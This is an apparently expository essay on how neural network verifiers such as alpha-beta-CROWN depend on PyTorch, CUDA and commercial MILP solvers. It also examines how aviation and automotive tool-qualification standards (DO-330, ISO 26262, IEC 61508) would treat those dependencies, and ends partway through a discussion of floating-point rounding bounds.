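# Trusting PyTorch, CUDA and commercial MILP solvers inside neural network verifiers

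## What a neural network verifier depends on

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region. Engineers want such proofs for networks in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, because testing leaves most inputs untried. The verifier returns "verified", "violated" with a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property), or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise to decide.

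A verifier's developers write only part of the software that produces its verdicts. Most of the arithmetic is done by general-purpose packages: PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks; CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for computing on its graphics processors (GPUs); and optimisation solvers such as Gurobi, a closed-source commercial product. Anyone who submits a "verified" verdict as evidence that an aircraft is safe therefore has to account for a large amount of code that the verifier's developers neither wrote nor control. The harm an error in that code can do depends on what the verifier uses the code for.

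### The verification problem

A simple neural network alternates two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds constants. An activation step then applies a nonlinear function to each result, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the verification problem in one line:

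F(x) > 0 for every x in B.

Here B is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and F combines the network with the property. For an image classifier, B might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount, and F might be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If F is positive over the whole box, the correct class scores higher than the rival for every image in it.

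The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero), and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function. With n undecided neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called ACAS Xu, which consists of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. These networks are small by modern standards but still have 300 neurons each.

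### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The toy function N(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, is enough to show the main techniques. The input x ranges from 0 to 1, and the property to verify is N(x) > 2.5. In the standard form, this is F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.5 > 0. The property holds because a ReLU is never negative.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. The number entering the ReLU, z = 2x − 1, lies between ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the neuron could be on or off. The verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve by two straight lines that enclose it over this range:

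αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Substituting the lower line gives F(x) ≥ α(2x − 1) + 0.5. The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum over the box is at a corner, and the verifier can find it without a search. With α = 0 the minimum is 0.5, which is positive, so the verifier returns "verified". With α = 1 the minimum is −0.5, at x = 0, and the attempt is inconclusive. Both bounds are valid, but the second is too loose to prove that F is positive.

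In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, multiplies by the previous layer's weight matrix, and repeats until only the inputs remain. Each neuron's two lines depend on its ℓ and u, which the verifier can obtain by running the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at that neuron. Almost all of this is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

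When the bound is too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound. It divides the region into cases, bounds each case separately, and discards a case once its bound shows that it cannot contain a counterexample. If the toy verifier had stayed with α = 1, it could have cut the box at x = 0.5. On the left half the neuron is always off, so F is exactly 0.5. On the right half the neuron is always on, so F is 2x − 0.5, which never falls below 0.5. Both halves pass, and together they cover the box.

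A verifier can also split on the neurons, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes how earlier tools handed each case to a solver for linear programming (LP), the problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints, and how bound propagation on GPUs could do the same job much faster. With this change, trusting a bound meant trusting a GPU computation instead of an LP solver.

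The proofs behind these methods assume real-number arithmetic. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that backward propagation always ends with a valid lower bound, but a computer carries out the steps in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a limited number of digits. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. A claim of soundness has a definite meaning only if it specifies whether the network is modeled in real numbers or as one particular floating-point execution.

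### The same neuron as an integer program

The other classic approach turns the whole question over to a solver. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To express y = ReLU(z) in this form, one adds a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1 and writes four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. Textbooks call this a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M used to switch a constraint on or off. Here ℓ and u take the place of M.

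For the toy neuron, the solver minimises y + 0.5 subject to z = 2x − 1, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the four constraints with ℓ = −1 and u = 1. The minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. Alternatively, the verifier can add the constraint y + 0.5 ≤ 0, which describes a counterexample, and have the solver check whether any solution exists. If the solver returns "infeasible", the property is verified.

The solver also uses branch and bound. It first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same upper line as bound propagation, and then splits on δ where necessary. It computes in floating point too, and it accepts a constraint as satisfied when the violation is smaller than a set tolerance.

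MIPVerify, a package for the Julia programming language, is built this way. It either finds the closest adversarial example to a chosen input (the smallest change that alters the network's answer) or proves that none exists within a stated family of changes. MIPVerify's own code prepares the problem and passes it to a solver. It works with any solver supported by the Julia modelling library JuMP, and its documentation recommends Gurobi or the open-source HiGHS. An applicant who distrusts one solver can substitute another, but the proof will always depend on some solver's finding that the problem is infeasible.

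### What α,β-CROWN runs on

The leading current tool, α,β-CROWN, depends on more layers of software. It won VNN-COMP 2026, the annual contest between verifiers, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances on the regular track. Engineering products are also starting to support it. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of the company's Deep Learning Toolbox how to run the verifier on the collision-avoidance networks through a support package.

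Its core is auto_LiRPA, a library from the same project that goes through a PyTorch computation one operation at a time and derives bounds for any point in it. auto_LiRPA's *Installation* page lists Python 3.11 or later and PyTorch 2.0 or later as requirements, and recommends a PyTorch build that matches the user's system. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries sit below PyTorch and supply fast routines for operations such as matrix products. Below them are the GPU driver and then the chip.

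| Layer | Part in a verdict | Requirement or example |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own code | Enclosing lines, bound propagation, splitting, record of open cases | Open source |
| Python | Runs that code | 3.11 or later |
| PyTorch | Array arithmetic and gradients | 2.0 or later |
| CUDA libraries and GPU driver | Carry out PyTorch's operations on the GPU | Must suit the PyTorch build and the GPU |
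| GPU | Performs the arithmetic | NVIDIA A10G, 24 GB, in VNN-COMP 2026 |
| Gurobi | Solves MILPs for some smaller networks | Licence, for certain benchmarks |
| CPLEX (IBM's solver) | Supplies extra constraints that tighten bounds | 22.1.0 or later, for one benchmark |

The "or later" in the requirement allows many PyTorch releases, each with its own CUDA libraries, so a verdict obtained with one combination is evidence about that combination and not necessarily about others. The project's environment file narrows the choice by fixing package versions, but the driver and chip still depend on the user's machine.

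Whether the verifier uses a commercial solver depends on the benchmark. As of January 2025, α,β-CROWN's *Instructions for running the VNN-COMP benchmarks* required Gurobi for four sets (eran, mnistfc, marabou-cifar10 and verivital) and CPLEX for oval21, and stated that the others did not depend on Gurobi. For the 2026 competition, the team listed a Gurobi licence for "certain benchmarks" without naming them. Two "verified" verdicts from the same tool can therefore rest on different software, so an applicant has to know which software produced the verdict being offered.

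GPU memory also limits the size of the networks a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations must hold the weights and the coefficients of the enclosing lines in the memory of a single GPU. They spread these matrices over several GPUs, which roughly halves peak memory when two are used. This allows larger networks to be verified, but the verifier then also depends on data being exchanged correctly between the GPUs.

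Other verifiers use different software but depend on it in a similar way. Among the 2026 entrants that Ladner and colleagues list, NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for linear programs, n2v combines PyTorch with HiGHS, nnenum uses the open-source solver GLPK, Bright runs on the numerical library JAX, and both CORA and NNV need MATLAB. The runner-up, Vibecheck, complicates the idea of a tool's "own" code, because its developers produced it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

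### False proofs and false alarms

An error in any of these layers can lead to a false proof, which is a "verified" verdict for a property that does not hold, or a false alarm, which is a "violated" verdict for a property that does hold. A false proof is much more serious because it leaves a hazard undetected, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation.

One wrong limit can make a verifier accept a false property, as the toy neuron shows. The property N(x) < 3.5 is false for this neuron because N(1) = 4. A correct verifier computes that N(x) can be as large as 4 and does not return "verified". But if a faulty library routine returns u = 0 instead of u = 1 as the upper limit on z, the verifier treats the neuron as always off, computes that N(x) is always 3, and returns "verified".

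Using an MILP solver would not help if the encoding used the same faulty limit. With u = 0, the third constraint forces y = 0 and the second then keeps x at or below 0.5, so the encoding excludes the inputs that violate the property. Even a flawless solver would confirm the false proof. This matters particularly for α,β-CROWN because its MILP route takes the limits on each neuron from bound propagation, so a verdict from Gurobi also depends on PyTorch and CUDA.

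A false alarm is much easier to catch, because the verifier supplies a counterexample and anyone can run the network on that input. VNN-COMP does this routinely. In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a separate program for executing networks. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly, but the output was allowed a tolerance of 0.0001. If the output met the conditions for a violation only within that tolerance, the tool still received its points, but its answer could not count against another tool that had returned "verified". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this check is itself a floating-point computation, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass on one machine and fail on another.

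The competition has no comparable check for "verified". The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, and when tools disagree they put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. An undetected false proof earns the same 10 points as a genuine one, while a detected error loses 150. On the regular track, α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 "verified" verdicts, and the organisers recorded one error for it, in a column that combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples. That is an impressive record for a tool that depends on so many layers of software, but it includes only the errors that were detected.

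### One "verified" verdict, step by step

The trusted base of a verdict is everything that must work correctly for "verified" to be true. A step belongs to it if a wrong output from that step could produce a false proof. Other steps only guide the search, so a wrong output can waste time or leave the answer at "unknown", but anything the verifier then proves is still true.

An ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose the property to verify is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score within a given range of dangerous encounters. The verifier reaches a verdict in the following steps, based on the pipeline that Li and colleagues set out.

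1. **Loading.** The verifier reads the network and the property from two files and builds a PyTorch computation. The property becomes four differences (the score for "clear of conflict" minus each of the others), at least one of which must be positive at every input. The translation decides the verdict, because everything afterwards concerns the translated version. Mistakes here are a realistic worry: the first version of VNN-LIB, the common format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, and each tool's parser accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.

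2. **Attack.** Before trying to prove anything, the verifier searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. A broken attack may miss a real violation, but missing it proves nothing, and the verifier still has to establish its bounds. This step only steers.

3. **Limits on each neuron.** PyTorch passes the matrix products to CUDA, the GPU computes them, and the verifier accepts the resulting ℓ and u without a separate check. They decide the verdict, as the faulty u = 0 showed.

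4. **Choice of slopes.** The verifier adjusts the α values by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. PyTorch computes the gradients, and here an error is harmless: every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so a bad gradient leads to a loose bound and never to a false one. The operation that keeps each slope inside that range is a different matter. With α = 1.5 the "lower" line would rise above the ReLU for positive z, and the proof would collapse.

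5. **Comparison with zero.** The verifier computes the lowest value of each linear bound over the box. If one of the four differences stays positive throughout, the box is safe. Both the arithmetic and the comparison decide the verdict.

6. **Splitting.** If no difference passes, the verifier cuts the box in two and repeats steps 3 to 5 on the halves, with up to tens of thousands of boxes on the GPU at once. Which input to cut only affects speed. But the pieces must cover the original box, and the list of open cases must lose a piece only after a valid proof, because the verifier returns "verified" when the list is empty. Suppose that a GPU computation fails and returns NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number". Any ordinary comparison with NaN comes out false. A program that discards a box when its bound is greater than zero would keep this one. A program that keeps a box only when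 its bound is at most zero would drop it, and the gap in the proof would leave no trace in the verdict.

On benchmarks that need a solver, Gurobi's answer replaces some of these bounds and decides the verdict in the same way. CPLEX speeds up verification by supplying cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional values of δ and so tighten the bound. If a cutting plane also excluded a genuine behaviour of the network, the verifier could report a false property as "verified".

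The same component can therefore both steer a verifier and decide its result, as PyTorch does when it computes gradients for the first purpose and matrix products for the second in a single run. Much of PyTorch's work is heuristic, but that does not justify removing it from the trusted base. One can instead separate its uses and ask which outputs need protection. The documentation of TorchLean, a project that brings neural networks into the proof assistant Lean, makes this distinction. Its *Verification* chapter allows a Python verifier to optimise slopes and a CUDA kernel to supply values, but neither program's output counts as a theorem merely because the program produced it.

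### Why a certification authority asks about the tool

Aviation has long had a procedure for software that helps to produce safety evidence. RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (DO-330, 2011) defines a tool as any program that helps to develop, test or analyse another program, which includes a verifier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-115D*, recognises both DO-330 and DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

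In tool qualification, an applicant shows that a tool can be relied on for one stated use in one specific system. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. This matters because engineers may skip a set of tests when a verifier returns "verified", and if the proof is false, nothing replaces the safeguard those tests provided. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a vendor of test tools, quotes the standard's aim as confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the activity the tool replaces. DO-330 grades the effort from TQL-1, the most demanding tool qualification level, to TQL-5. It also has a rule for external components, its term for software, such as PyTorch or Gurobi, that a tool uses but the tool's developer does not control.

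The condition about unverified output is directly relevant to neural network verifiers. A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample that can be used to check it, but α,β-CROWN provides no way to check a "verified" verdict. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

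## The view that testing the whole tool is enough

The least demanding position is that PyTorch, CUDA and Gurobi need no qualification of their own. The applicant qualifies the verifier as a whole by running it on problems with known answers, using the same installation that will produce the safety evidence. If a library error matters, some of those tests should fail.

Aviation guidance supports this position better than many researchers expect. In *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a talk from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, Cofer (2015) contrasted the standard that researchers in formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software) believe a tool must meet with the lower standard that aviation sets for verification tools.

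### What DO-330 requires for external components

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, lists three requirements for external components such as PyTorch or Gurobi:

- The description of the tool's design must identify every external component and the tool's interfaces to it.
- Reviewers of the tool's architecture must confirm that this identification and these interfaces are correct. This applies at TQL-1 and TQL-2.
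- Tests based on the tool's requirements must exercise the interface and the functionality of each external function that the tool uses. This applies at TQL-1 only.

None of these requires evidence about how the component's own developers worked. Even at TQL-1, the applicant tests the external functions as part of testing the tool. Pothon's examples of external components are modest: file management routines, memory allocation calls, and command-line or display routines. For α,β-CROWN, the list would include PyTorch's matrix operations and, on some benchmarks, the Gurobi functions that build and solve a model.

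A tool's qualification level (TQL) depends on what the applicant uses it for and on the software level of the aircraft function, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure is a minor problem). Unlike a code generator, which can insert an error into airborne software, a verifier cannot change the network it examines. It can only fail to detect an error, so its level is TQL-4 or TQL-5.

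| Use of the tool | Software level | TQL | Review of external components | Tests of each external function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | A | TQL-1 | Yes | Yes |
| Produces part of the airborne software | B | TQL-2 | Yes | No |
| Produces part of the airborne software | C | TQL-3 | No | No |
| Produces part of the airborne software | D | TQL-4 | No | No |
| Verifies, and its result also justifies dropping other activities | A, B | TQL-4 | No | No |
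| Verifies, and its result also justifies dropping other activities | C, D | TQL-5 | No | No |
| Verifies, and earns credit for that activity alone | A to D | TQL-5 | No | No |

The same verifier can therefore need TQL-4 in one project and TQL-5 in another. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, gives an example of the more ambitious claim, in which engineers formally prove that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then skip the unit tests. Pothon explains that this requires stricter qualification because DO-178C relies on several successive activities to catch errors, and the applicant is using the result of one to justify removing another. An applicant who uses a "verified" result only to show that a collision-avoidance network satisfies a property can stay at TQL-5, but needs TQL-4 if they also use it to cancel a simulation campaign for level A software.

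Lawford reproduces a count of 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 24 more at TQL-4. The additions include requirements that describe everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool meets those requirements. An architecture description of α,β-CROWN that left out PyTorch would be unlikely to satisfy a reviewer, so reviewers would see such components at TQL-4 even though the specific review of them does not apply. Pothon notes that if the applicant cannot assemble the data, the tool can still qualify at TQL-5 with a narrower claim.

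### What remains at TQL-5

*FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, describes TQL-5 as "a full black box approach". The Forum is a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, and its papers are not official guidance. The paper reports that most tools fall at this level, and that TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1. According to Pothon, the drafting committee wanted to avoid making the requirements for verification tools stricter, so an applicant can qualify one at TQL-5 without any data from its developer. This suits a closed-source solver, whose vendor may never have produced such data.

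In *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), the Forum similarly concludes that the programs developers use to build or test a tool need no qualification if the tool itself is at TQL-5. This covers a compiler or a test harness, but not directly a library that runs inside the tool, such as PyTorch.

The applicant doesn't have to prove the verifier's code correct either. Cofer points out that DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires evidence that the underlying method is sound, typically from peer-reviewed papers, and leaves the soundness of the tool to qualification. For bound propagation, the theorem that Li and colleagues cite would be suitable evidence, although it assumes real-number arithmetic and doesn't cover rounding on a GPU.

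The main work left is testing. The applicant writes operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for its user, then installs the tool and tests it against them. The objective, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes in another of its papers, covers the functions and outputs of the tool as installed in its operational environment. The tests therefore exercise PyTorch, the CUDA libraries, the driver and the chip together.

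Vendors already sell qualification material of this kind. AbsInt (2025), which makes the static analysers Astrée and aiT, offers kits with functional requirements, test cases, a table linking the two, and a framework for running the tests in the user's context.

For a neural network verifier, the central requirement might be that it returns "verified" only if the property holds throughout the box, for ReLU networks of a stated size on a stated computer. Tests for false proofs are easy to produce. The applicant picks an input, runs the network on it, and writes a property that the output violates. The toy network from the previous section gives N(1) = 4, so "N(x) < 3.99" is false, and a verifier that returns "verified" for it has failed. An applicant can generate thousands of such cases, with margins from large to tiny, without needing a second verifier to supply the answers.

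Qualifying a solver by testing has a precedent. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the case of Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver that Airbus used in verifying C code for the A350. SMT solvers decide whether logical formulas that involve arithmetic and similar theories can be satisfied. The French research institute Inria wrote a 65-page description of the modules to be qualified, derived precise requirements from it, and built a version of the solver that recorded which requirements each run exercised. It disabled every feature outside the qualified set and ran about 600 tests. The work took two to three person-months, and Tinelli notes that it would have to be repeated for each new version.

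Such precedents are uncommon. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a 2014–2016 study that the agency commissioned because formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification. Its case study, the model checker Kind 2, also depends on outside solvers, but its qualification was simulated.

### Known problems in PyTorch and in a commercial solver

At every level, the applicant must analyse how the tool's known problems might affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be "somewhat difficult" without data from the vendor. The committee included the requirement anyway, because a known limitation might reduce the credit an applicant can claim.

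Eclipse's *How-To Qualify Eclipse-Based Tools* (2012), a guide for tools built on the Eclipse programming platform, gives a workable method for handling known errors. The user traces each error to the operational requirement it violates, then looks for a check or a restriction on use that contains it. If there is none, the user stops relying on the affected function by default. In the guide's example, a compiler has a faulty optimisation, so the user stays below the optimisation level at which the error occurs.

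PyTorch's developers keep a public issue tracker, so an applicant could apply this method to it directly. The applicant would first list the operations that determine a verdict. For an ACAS Xu network, these are only matrix products, additions, minima and maxima, comparisons, and the indexing that tracks open boxes. The applicant could then set aside reports about other operations, number formats, devices or releases.

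The remaining reports would differ in importance. A crash produces no verdict, and a wrong gradient only loosens a bound. But if a user reported that a matrix product silently returns wrong values for certain array shapes on one family of GPUs, the applicant would have to show that the verifier never uses those shapes on that hardware, move the computation to the CPU, or change the release.

Much of this sorting needs someone who knows the library well, because users often report a symptom without knowing its cause. The sorting also continues indefinitely, because people keep finding errors in a release after an applicant has frozen it. The developers usually fix these errors in later releases, so the applicant has to choose between an old release with a growing list of known errors and a new one that needs a fresh analysis.

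A closed-source solver gives the applicant less information about its errors. If the vendor's release notes list mainly errors it has already fixed, the applicant has to wait for the next version's notes to learn about known problems in the version in use, and even then the list is incomplete. Suppose the vendor announces that it has fixed a rare case in which the solver declared a feasible model infeasible. In a verifier, that error would produce a false proof. The applicant cannot read the code to find out which models trigger it, and is unlikely to find out from a one-line note.

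The applicant could ask the vendor for details, or turn off the feature involved if the vendor names it. It would be more reliable to keep every MILP model behind the submitted evidence and solve it again with the repaired version. If neither is possible, Eclipse's default would mean no longer relying on "infeasible" answers, so the verifier could not use MILP for its proofs.

Known-problem analysis also misses numerical errors that occur when software works as documented, because nobody will report them as bugs. Examples are ordinary rounding in PyTorch and a solver accepting a slightly violated constraint within its stated tolerance. An applicant has to deal with both in the operational requirements, for example by accepting a "verified" verdict only when the bound exceeds zero by a justified margin.

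### Changes of version and service history

The qualification applies to the installation the applicant tested. Eclipse's guide has the user record the tool's version, the versions of its plugins, the hardware, the operating system's configuration and the installed options. For α,β-CROWN, the equivalent record would include the PyTorch build, the CUDA libraries, the driver, the GPU model and, where relevant, the solver's version and settings.

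DO-330 treats a change in the tool's environment, such as Pothon's example of a new workstation, more leniently than a change in the tool. The user can assess the impact of an environment change without the developer, by showing that the developer's test environment still represents the user's own and by analysing the operational tests. If the tool itself changes, the impact analysis must identify what needs verifying again.

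It is debatable which rule should cover a new PyTorch release. The user installs PyTorch separately, much like an operating system, but it performs the proof's arithmetic. The cautious course is to treat it as part of the tool and repeat all the operational tests. EASA's guidance on tools from the era of the previous standard, DO-178B, makes the distinction less important at TQL-5, because after either kind of change the applicant analyses the impact and then reverifies or requalifies the tool.

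An automated test suite reduces the cost of this, but the analysis and paperwork can still be expensive. *OS and Platform Independent Tool Qualification in Safety Critical Systems* (Kumar, Eswaran and colleagues, 2022) warns that requalification may cost more than the system under development when an applicant cannot show that a new operating system version is equivalent to the old one. Research tools change especially quickly. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software model checker, notes that every release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. An applicant who qualified α,β-CROWN would probably have to stay with one version while the project released newer ones.

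Service history can support a stronger claim over time. Pothon describes a route in which an applicant first qualifies a tool at TQL-5 and keeps records while engineers continue their other verification activities. If some of those activities never detect an error, the applicant can propose dropping them and qualifying the tool at TQL-4, with the records as additional evidence. For a verifier, engineers would need to keep simulating the network after each "verified" verdict. Such records lose much of their value if the software the verifier depends on changes every few months.

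An applicant also cannot simply cite Gurobi's years of use in other industries. A logistics company has little reason to notice if the solver wrongly excludes a slightly better delivery plan, but in a verifier the excluded solution might be the only counterexample.

### How ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 treat the tool

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, also start from the tool as a whole. Lawford quotes the main clauses in a comparison he calls preliminary.

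Under part 8 of ISO 26262, the user first decides whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. The user then rates the confidence that some measure would prevent or detect the malfunction as high, medium or lower. The two answers determine a tool confidence level from TCL1, which needs no qualification, to TCL3. A verifier can miss an error, so if nothing checks its "verified" verdicts, confidence in detection falls in the lowest category and the result is TCL3. A wrong matrix product from CUDA that leads to a false proof counts as a malfunction of the verifier, because the classification depends on what the tool does, regardless of which part failed.

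Engineers have applied these rules to a formal tool by testing alone. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying NuSMV, a model checker, by treating it as a black box and running a set of test cases. The stated aim was to demonstrate the tool's accuracy, and a subset of the possible cases was enough for that.

Part 3 of IEC 61508 gives more reason to look inside the tool. Lawford places verification tools in T2, the middle of the standard's three tool classes. For classes T2 and T3, clause 7.4.4.5 requires an assessment of how far the user relies on the tool and of the "potential failure mechanisms" that may affect the executable software, with measures to mitigate them. A solver's tolerance is a plausible failure mechanism, whoever wrote the solver. An assessor who takes the clause seriously will want to know what the verifier runs on,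 even if the applicant replies that a verifier affects the airborne or automotive software only indirectly. None of the clauses that Lawford quotes from either standard distinguishes a tool's own code from its libraries.

### How much a finite test suite shows

A MILP solver simplifies the model and rescales its numbers, then chooses a sequence of linear programs, adds cutting planes and branches. Each choice depends on the values in the model, so the solver can take different paths through its code and accumulate different rounding errors on two networks that have the same shape but different weights. A test suite samples very few of these paths.

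A clean record on several hundred problems is weak evidence against rare errors. Suppose an applicant draws n false properties at random from the kind the verifier will be used on, and the verifier returns "verified" for none of them. If p is the probability that it gives a false proof for such a property, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper limit on p of about 3/n. With 600 tests, the number in Alt-Ergo's case, the limit is 0.5 percent, or one in 200. A limit of one in a million would take about three million clean tests. Inria chose its tests to cover requirements and did not draw them at random, so the formula does not measure the quality of that suite.

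Tests of the final verdict also miss errors in the intermediate bounds. A branch-and-bound proof may depend on tens of thousands of bounds. If the property is true, "verified" is the right answer even when some of them are wrong. If the property is false, a wrong bound is exposed only when it makes the verifier discard a box that contains a counterexample. Most of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 "verified" verdicts in VNN-COMP 2026 could therefore be correct even if some of the bounds behind them are invalid.

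Better tests can reduce this problem. An applicant can record individual bounds and run the network at many points inside each box. Any output below the recorded lower bound reveals an error. Tests can also focus on the arithmetic. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) generates tests for tools that check models in Simulink, MathWorks' graphical modelling language, focusing particularly on the numerical behaviour of each type of block. The suite can serve as a kind of qualification kit, but it covers a limited set of features. A comparable suite for a verifier could test each type of layer thoroughly and still leave most combinations of layers and weights untested.

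Tinelli considers the traditional process infeasible for the major SMT solvers. Alt-Ergo has about 10,000 lines of code, while the larger solvers have 100,000 to 250,000. If effort grew in proportion to code size, the two to three person-months for Alt-Ergo would become roughly 20 to 75 for each version of a larger solver. That estimate is crude, and a black-box qualification at TQL-5 would not require a module-by-module description like Inria's. But Inria relied on that description to relate its tests to the solver's reasoning. An applicant cannot write one for Gurobi, because only the vendor knows the algorithms in enough detail.

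### The comparison with compilers and operating systems

A defender of whole-tool testing can answer that the same objection would rule out every tool that aviation already accepts. Those tools run on operating systems with millions of lines of code, and their developers built them with ordinary compilers. No test suite covers all the paths through that software either. The Forum for Aeronautical Software even lists the compiler for the airborne code among the tools that typically need no qualification. If a program that produces airborne code can go unqualified, it seems odd to demand more of a library inside a tool that produces none.

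The comparison is fair for much of the software a verifier depends on. Python, the file system and the compiler that built PyTorch do the same kind of work in a verifier as in any other tool. Their errors tend to cause crashes or obviously wrong output, and every run of the operational tests exercises all three.

The airborne compiler is a poor example, however. The Forum leaves it unqualified because engineers verify its output when they test the application. Nobody verifies a "verified" verdict this way, which is why the verifier needs qualification.

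Tests also cover compilers and solvers differently. A compiler translates a tool once, and the applicant then tests and uses the same machine code. Any mistake the compiler made is therefore present in every test, although a test must reach the affected code to reveal it. A solver does new work on every problem, so when the applicant submits a new network, Gurobi's search may follow a path that the tests never took.

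Alt-Ergo corresponds to Gurobi in this comparison, since both decide whether a counterexample can exist. Inria could give less attention to the OCaml compiler and the operating system, but it specified the solver's reasoning, restricted its features and tested it against dedicated requirements. The case is good evidence that testing can qualify a solver, but it does not support ignoring the solver.

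PyTorch lies somewhere in between. A verifier that uses only bound propagation, run for one ACAS Xu network on one fixed installation, repeats a small set of matrix operations with the same weights and much the same array shapes, so the applicant can test those operations intensively. The values still change from box to box, so rounding needs a separate argument, but the tests resemble actual use much more closely than they do with Gurobi. Whole-tool testing is therefore easier to defend for a verdict from bound propagation on a fixed network than for one that depends on a commercial solver reporting that a new model is infeasible.

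## The view that assurance must reach the components, or they must be replaced

Whole-tool testing gives its weakest evidence about components that do new work on every problem. A stricter view therefore holds that if a wrong matrix product from CUDA or a wrong "infeasible" answer from Gurobi can make the verifier report a false property as "verified", the applicant needs separate evidence about that component. The evidence would cover how the supplier developed and tested the component and what accuracy it guarantees. If the supplier cannot provide this, the verifier's developers should replace the component with code they control.

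DO-330 does not ask for this at TQL-4 or TQL-5, so the case rests on what a proof needs and on what suppliers offer.

### The case for assuring the arithmetic

A "verified" verdict depends on the arithmetic used to compute it. The theorem behind bound propagation assumes exact arithmetic, and a program keeps the theorem's guarantee only if rounding never raises a lower bound or lowers an upper bound.

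Suppose a computer stores three decimal digits and needs an upper limit for 1/3. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.333, which is below 1/3. Directed rounding, which rounds upper limits up and lower limits down, gives 0.334, which is slightly loose but valid. PyTorch's ordinary operations round to nearest, so a verifier that uses their results unchanged has no strict guarantee.

In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) acknowledge that their tool, like the leading verifiers, is sound only "modulo floating-point rounding". This qualification hardly matters when a property holds by a wide margin, but rounding may determine the verdict when a bound exceeds zero by only a millionth.

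Testing the arithmetic separately is difficult because the supplier does not fully specify it. A tester needs to know what answer to expect, but knowing that the library multiplies two matrices does not determine the exact answer, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In single precision, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A GPU divides long sums among many threads, and the order of addition depends on the routine that the library picks.

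NVIDIA's release notes, *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, describe two schemes for emulating double-precision matrix products with lower-precision operations. cuBLAS, the CUDA library for linear algebra, uses the newer scheme when it is faster than the older one, so the same call can use different arithmetic on different chips or after an update.

A tester can get by with less than a full specification, however. For a sum of n products a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, a textbook result limits the rounding error whatever the order of addition:

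|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ(|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|), where γₙ = nu/(1 − nu).

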